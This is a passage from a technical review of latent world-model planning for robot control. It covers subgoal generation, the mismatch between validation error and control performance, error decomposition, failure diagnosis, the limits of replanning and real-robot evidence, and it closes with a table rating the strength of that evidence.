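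*FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) generates subgoals with a network separate from the world model, trained on demonstration videos without action labels. Given a task, this network predicts the next few latent states on the way to completing it. A planner then uses the frozen world model to search for actions that reach the first of these states, and the cycle repeats.

In a test of the effect of distance, the robot started $d$ steps before the end of a held-out demonstration and was allowed $2d$ steps. As $d$ grew, two planners that aim at a goal image got worse, one that searched directly for actions and HWM, which first searched for intermediate targets. FF-JEPA's success stayed about level and was comparable to that of Diffusion Policy, which learns actions directly from the same demonstrations with action labels. The next table covers complete tasks. Push-T scores are the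 share of the target area that the block covers, and the others are success rates in per cent.

| Method | Push-T | LIBERO-Goal (kitchen tasks for an arm) | Basement (navigation on four legs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-image planner | 0.15 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| HWM | 0.41 | 5.3 | 29.3 |
| FF-JEPA, one predicted subgoal | 0.82 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| FF-JEPA, sampled subgoals | 0.76 | 82.5 | 90.7 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.86 | 94.5 | 65.2 |

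FF-JEPA learned from task demonstrations that the goal-image planners never received, so the gap between them reflects that information as well as the shorter searches. The goal-image planners' LIBERO-Goal scores also come from different starting states, and all results are averages of two training runs in simulation. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but its direction agrees with the results of Alrasheed and colleagues, who moved only the target.

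### Low validation error, poor control

Researchers usually decide when to stop training, and which model to use, by measuring prediction error on held-out recordings. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) showed that this can select the wrong model. Objective mismatch means training a model to maximise the probability of the recorded next states in the hope of improving a different quantity, the return.

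One study trained 1,000 models of a pole on a cart and 2,400 of a simulated running robot, and planned with each one. Models that assigned higher likelihood to recordings of expert behaviour tended to earn more reward when used for planning. When likelihood was measured on data covering the whole state space, it had no clear relationship with reward. A model can gain likelihood by improving its predictions in states the controller never visits.

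In one experiment, researchers adjusted only the last layer of a cart-pole model, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. This shows that likelihood does little to constrain control performance, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training data near the best trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. Models trained only on points very close to that trajectory did worse, because the planner strayed into regions where the model had no training data. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the many later attempts to connect model training to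 the quality of the resulting actions.

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* derives the error that does matter to a planner. Let $\hat D(u)$ be the predicted distance to the goal after action sequence $u$, and $D(u)$ the distance after really executing it. The planner picks $\hat u$, the plan with the lowest $\hat D$, while $u^\star$ is the plan that is really best. If the two distances never differ by more than $g$ for any plan under consideration, then

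$$D(\hat u) \le \hat D(\hat u) + g \le \hat D(u^\star) + g \le D(u^\star) + 2g .$$

The middle step holds because the planner chose $\hat u$ to have the lowest predicted distance. For example, if every predicted distance is within 1 cm of the true distance, the chosen plan ends at most 2 cm farther from the goal than the best plan.

Validation error cannot replace $g$ because it is an average over recorded states, while $g$ is the largest error over all candidate plans, many of which lead to unrecorded states. A model can predict every recording perfectly and still wrongly predict that an unrecorded push reaches the goal. If the model is right about the best plan, overestimating how far from the goal other plans end does no harm, because the planner still rejects them. But underestimating that distance can make the planner choose a worse plan.

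The experiments trained latent models on TwoRoom and Push-T with two training objectives and three random seeds each. Three Push-T models had nearly equal validation losses (0.0089 to 0.0103), but their planning success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. Across all runs, the rank correlation between validation loss and success was 0.024. Rollout accuracy on states that the planner's candidate actions reach had a rank correlation of 0.62 with success.

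Twelve runs are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The 0.024 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.6, and the 0.62 with anything from just above 0 to about 0.9. A correlation is also harder to detect among models with nearly equal losses. The paper acknowledges that the measure on reachable states was no better for choosing a model than measuring success itself. Its theorem is a stronger reason to distrust validation error than its correlations are.

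*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of prediction error falling while planning gets worse. LeWM trains its encoder and predictor together, with an extra loss term that keeps the latent vectors spread out. Removing this term let the encoder map different images to nearly the same vector. This made prediction trivial, so the error fell by four orders of magnitude, but planning success fell on every task.

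### Errors that change the ranking of plans

Even when a model works well, only part of its prediction error affects the choice of plan. Suppose three pushes would leave a block at 4, 5 and 6 cm, and the goal is at 10 cm. A model that predicts 1, 2 and 3 cm has a mean squared error of 9 cm², but a planner using it still chooses the third push, which is the best. A model that predicts 6, 5 and 4 cm has an error of only about 2.7 cm², but it leads the planner to choose the first push, which is the worst.

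Min and colleagues call the error that all candidates share the centre error, and the error in the differences between them the response error. The first model in the example has only centre error and the second only response error. For $K$ candidate plans with true outcomes $z_j$ and predictions $p_j$, the two add up exactly:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \lVert p_j - z_j \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar p - \bar z \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \lVert (p_j - \bar p) - (z_j - \bar z) \rVert^2 .$$

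One study tested four latent models, including DINO-WM and DreamerV3, on four tasks, with 256 starting states per task and 300 candidate plans for each state. Centre error was larger than response error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. The study then used the true outcomes to correct each error separately. In six combinations, correcting only the response error gave better plan rankings and better selected plans than correcting only the centre error, even though it left more total error. No combination showed a clear advantage for correcting the centre error.

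A shared error can still be harmful. If the goal in the example were at 2 cm, the first model would pick the second push even though the first is best. A separate test on LeWM executed the average of the selected plans, and in that test correcting the centre error worked better on two tasks. The two tests differed in several ways, and Min and colleagues do not know which of these caused the different results.

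Squared-error training also encourages a model to predict overly similar outcomes for different actions. If the predicted differences between plans have a cosine of 0.6 with the true differences, the normalised response error is 0.8 when they are the true size and 0.64 when they are shrunk to 60% of it. Shrinking them lowers the loss without teaching the model anything about what each action does. Min and colleagues trained 72 models with objectives meant to improve the predicted differences. Some of the objectives did, but none produced a confirmed gain in planning success across tasks over ordinary training for the same amount of time.

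### Telling a bad model from a bad cost

When a plan fails, the fault may lie in the predictions, in the cost that ranks them or in the search. Yin and colleagues found that search alone caused more than half of the failures in their tests. To separate the other two causes, Min and colleagues compare the same plans under predicted and real outcomes:

1. Restore the simulator to one starting state and execute a few hundred candidate plans from it.
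2. Rank the plans by the planner's usual cost, the latent distance between the predicted outcome and the goal.
3. Rank them again by the latent distance between the real outcome, passed through the encoder, and the goal.
4. Compare both rankings with the real physical distance to the goal.

If the ranking from step 3 is good and the one from step 2 is poor, the predictor is losing information that the encoder captured. If the ranking from step 3 is poor too, the latent distance is a bad measure of progress, and a better predictor would not help.

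For LeWM on Reacher, the rank correlation between latent distance and physical distance was 0.464 with predicted outcomes and 0.975 with real ones, so the poor ranking came from the predictor. On Push-T the correlation rose from 0.193 to 0.631, which suggests that both the predictor and the cost function contributed. On Cube, where an arm moves a block, it stayed near zero in both cases, and four other model families gave the same result. Among the plans tested there, latent distance was almost unrelated to the cube's distance from its target. All the candidate plans came from the last round of LeWM's own search, which makes them similar and hard to rank.

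The procedure requires a simulator that can return to an exact state. A real scene cannot be reset exactly, so on a physical robot engineers can only approximate the procedure by executing a handful of plans, resetting the scene by hand between them, and checking whether the plan that ended closest to the goal in latent distance also ended closest in centimetres.

In a third comparison, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the search with a fine-tuned vision-language-action policy, a network that turns images and instructions into robot actions. The policy proposed eight action sequences, and the world model only chose among them. With nearby subgoals, success on the 16 tasks rose from 65% to 77%. On seven tasks with room for improvement, choosing with the world model gave 82% of the gain from choosing with the real simulator, so its predictions were good enough for this purpose. On tasks with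 new objects or movements, success stayed near zero. The policy's proposals may all have been poor there, in which case no model could have picked a good one.

### A goal behind a wall

In TwoRoom, the planning objective can mislead a planner even when the model's predictions are good. If the goal is just behind a wall, the agent has to move away from it to reach the door. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (2026) reports that LeWM's standard controller succeeded on only 1.7% of distant goals. In a typical failure, the agent stops near the wall, where the latent distance to the goal is small.

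Planning can still fail when predictions are perfect. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) replaced the predictor with the exact outcome of each plan, and success with plain latent distance fell slightly. The predictor's errors may have sometimes made moving on look better than staying at the wall, and exact predictions would have removed this effect. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), replacing latent distance with a learned value function, which estimates the remaining time to the goal, brought most planners close to full success over 25 steps.

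Results on this task vary widely, however. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* measured success rates of 86% to 90% on TwoRoom with plain latent distance. Goal distances and time limits differ between the studies, but the result also depends on the particular model. In a preregistered test, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared goals in the same room with equally distant goals in the other room, and found a large, highly significant disadvantage for goals behind the wall. The effect disappeared after a change in how the planner drove the model, and also with a different checkpoint. A controller that knew the true positions reached all 110 goals of each type, so the task itself was not the obstacle. An effect that disappears this easily should be given little weight when it comes from a single trained model.

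Planning can also fail when the agent scores a plan only by where it ends and replans before finishing it. A plan that idles first and reaches the goal at the last step scores as well as one that goes there directly, so the agent can put off moving each time it replans.

In their 2026 workshop paper *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang tested two changes to how plans are scored in models like LeWM. Scoring the state at the end of the executed part of the plan fixed the failures on Push-T and TwoRoom. Summing the cost over all steps fixed them on most of a wider set of standard tasks. Neither change altered the model, so the earlier failures had made the models look worse than they were.

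Neither repair was enough for deceptive navigation, where the direct route leads away from a distant door. Among methods that reduce each plan to a single latent score, including scores based on a learned value, the best reached 26.5%. An interface that picks a waypoint and then uses a local controller to get there achieved between 78.8% and 92.7%. However, a simple baseline that retrieves the nearest match from the recordings also did well, so the gain may come more from the waypoints than from planning with the world model.

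### What replanning hides

With an error of 0.01 cm per step and a growth factor of 1.1, the error bound after 50 steps was 11.6 cm. If the robot observes its actual position every five steps and starts a new rollout from there, the bound never exceeds 0.06 cm during execution. Frequent replanning therefore lets a robot succeed at long tasks even if its model's long rollouts are useless. *HaM-World* makes this point about its own planner, which replans at every step and never needs accurate predictions 20 steps ahead. A high success rate with frequent replanning is evidence only about the model's short-range predictions.

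Replanning also limits the damage from the adversarial plans that a long search finds, since the agent can recover after the first few actions. It doesn't help when every new plan repeats the same mistake. In the tests by Alrasheed and colleagues, a new image after every step added only 7 percentage points when the rollout was too short to reach the goal, but 16 when it was long enough. An agent that stops at the wall in TwoRoom sees its true position but still calculates that staying there has the lowest cost. FF-JEPA failed similarly in Basement, where the version that predicts one subgoal kept predicting the same one while the robot was stuck at a corner. Sampling a new subgoal at each replan usually freed the robot.

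Replanning cannot correct an irreversible action. Suppose the table in the block-pushing task has no rim, and the model wrongly predicts that a hard push will leave the block at the edge. The next camera image shows the block on the floor, and no later plan can bring it back. The model has to predict that push correctly in advance, or the planner has to avoid pushes whose outcomes are uncertain. Frequent replanning may even give false confidence here, because it has worked for every mistake that could be undone.

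Sparse rewards cause a different problem. If the reward is 1 only when the block is in its marked position, and the block is 40 steps away, a 12-step planner predicts a return of 0 for every action sequence. The cross-entropy method then picks its elites at random each time it replans. The agent needs a rollout long enough to reach the reward, a critic that estimates the return beyond the rollout, or nearer subgoals. A longer rollout brings back the long-range prediction error that replanning over a short horizon had avoided.

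In agents such as Dreamer, new observations correct the state estimate but not the policy, which may have learned from overestimated rewards. Berger and colleagues found such overestimates in RSSM rollouts.

None of these studies directly measured how much irreversibility or sparse rewards reduce the benefit of replanning. The benchmarks mostly give an agent several chances. FF-JEPA's tests, for example, count success at any point within a limit of 300 to 600 steps, so a robot can recover from many mistakes.

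### Real robots

Most of this evidence comes from simulation. Alrasheed and colleagues repeated their ranking test on 2,958 recorded episodes from a real robot arm. The plannable range was zero to five recorded steps, no longer than in simulation. The action-conditioned model released with V-JEPA 2 favoured the recorded actions for targets one step ahead but was close to chance for targets ten steps ahead. That model was trained on data from a different robot, and the test compared rankings without moving an arm.

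Terver and colleagues tested planners on 16 videos of a real Franka arm, scoring how closely the planned actions matched those the arm made between a starting image and a goal image. Their best model scored 48.2, compared with 42.9 for V-JEPA 2's model, which they retrained, and 39.4 for DINO-WM. Larger encoders and deeper predictors raised the score on real video but did not improve success in simulation, so conclusions about model size from simulated tasks may not apply to real-world data. A planner with a low score may still reach the goal, because there may be several good ways to get there.

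Terver and colleagues trained models on real robot data and tested them in a simulated kitchen without further training. The best model reached its targets in 25% of episodes and placed objects correctly in 31%. The change from real to simulated images probably explains part of the poor transfer.

Physical robots have succeeded in some closed-loop tests. V-JEPA 2's model beat a vision-language-action policy at moving objects, but it planned greedily towards images of intermediate goals, so each target was close. ELVIS's sand-spraying robot succeeded with 15-step rollouts, frequent rewards and replanning at every decision. Neither test required planning for a distant goal without intermediate goals or frequent rewards.

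### Conditions and strength of evidence

| Condition | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Planning horizon too short or too long | *HaM-World* found the best horizon at 6 to 14 steps, with lower returns on three of four tasks at 20 | Moderate, because a longer horizon also makes the search harder |
| Goal beyond the end of the rollout | Success with the real simulator fell from 92% to 41% in the tests by Alrasheed and colleagues, and goal-image planners weakened with distance in the FF-JEPA tests | Strong in simulation |
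| Model chosen by validation error | Lambert and colleagues cut a model's reward from 176 to 98 without lowering its likelihood, and a change to LeWM's training lowered both its error and its success on every task | Strong that low error is not enough, weak on the exact correlations |
| Latent distance that ignores obstacles | Exact predictions did not help in TwoRoom, and the best single latent score reached 26.5% on deceptive navigation | Moderate, because one large effect vanished with another checkpoint |
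| Plans scored at a step the agent never executes | Vesessook and Yang repaired standard tasks by changing only the score | Weak to moderate, from one workshop paper |
| Replanning with a goal out of reach of the rollout | A new image at every step raised success from 23% to 30%, and from 36% to 52% with a longer rollout | Moderate, from one group and one main encoder |
| Irreversible actions or sparse rewards | An argument from how replanning works | Weak, with no direct measurement |
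| New objects or movements | Success stayed near zero even when the world model chose among a policy's proposals | Weak as evidence about the model, because the proposals may have been at fault |
| Real robots | Rankings on recorded data weakened within a few steps, and the closed-loop successes used near targets or frequent rewards | Weak to moderate, because most tests were offline |
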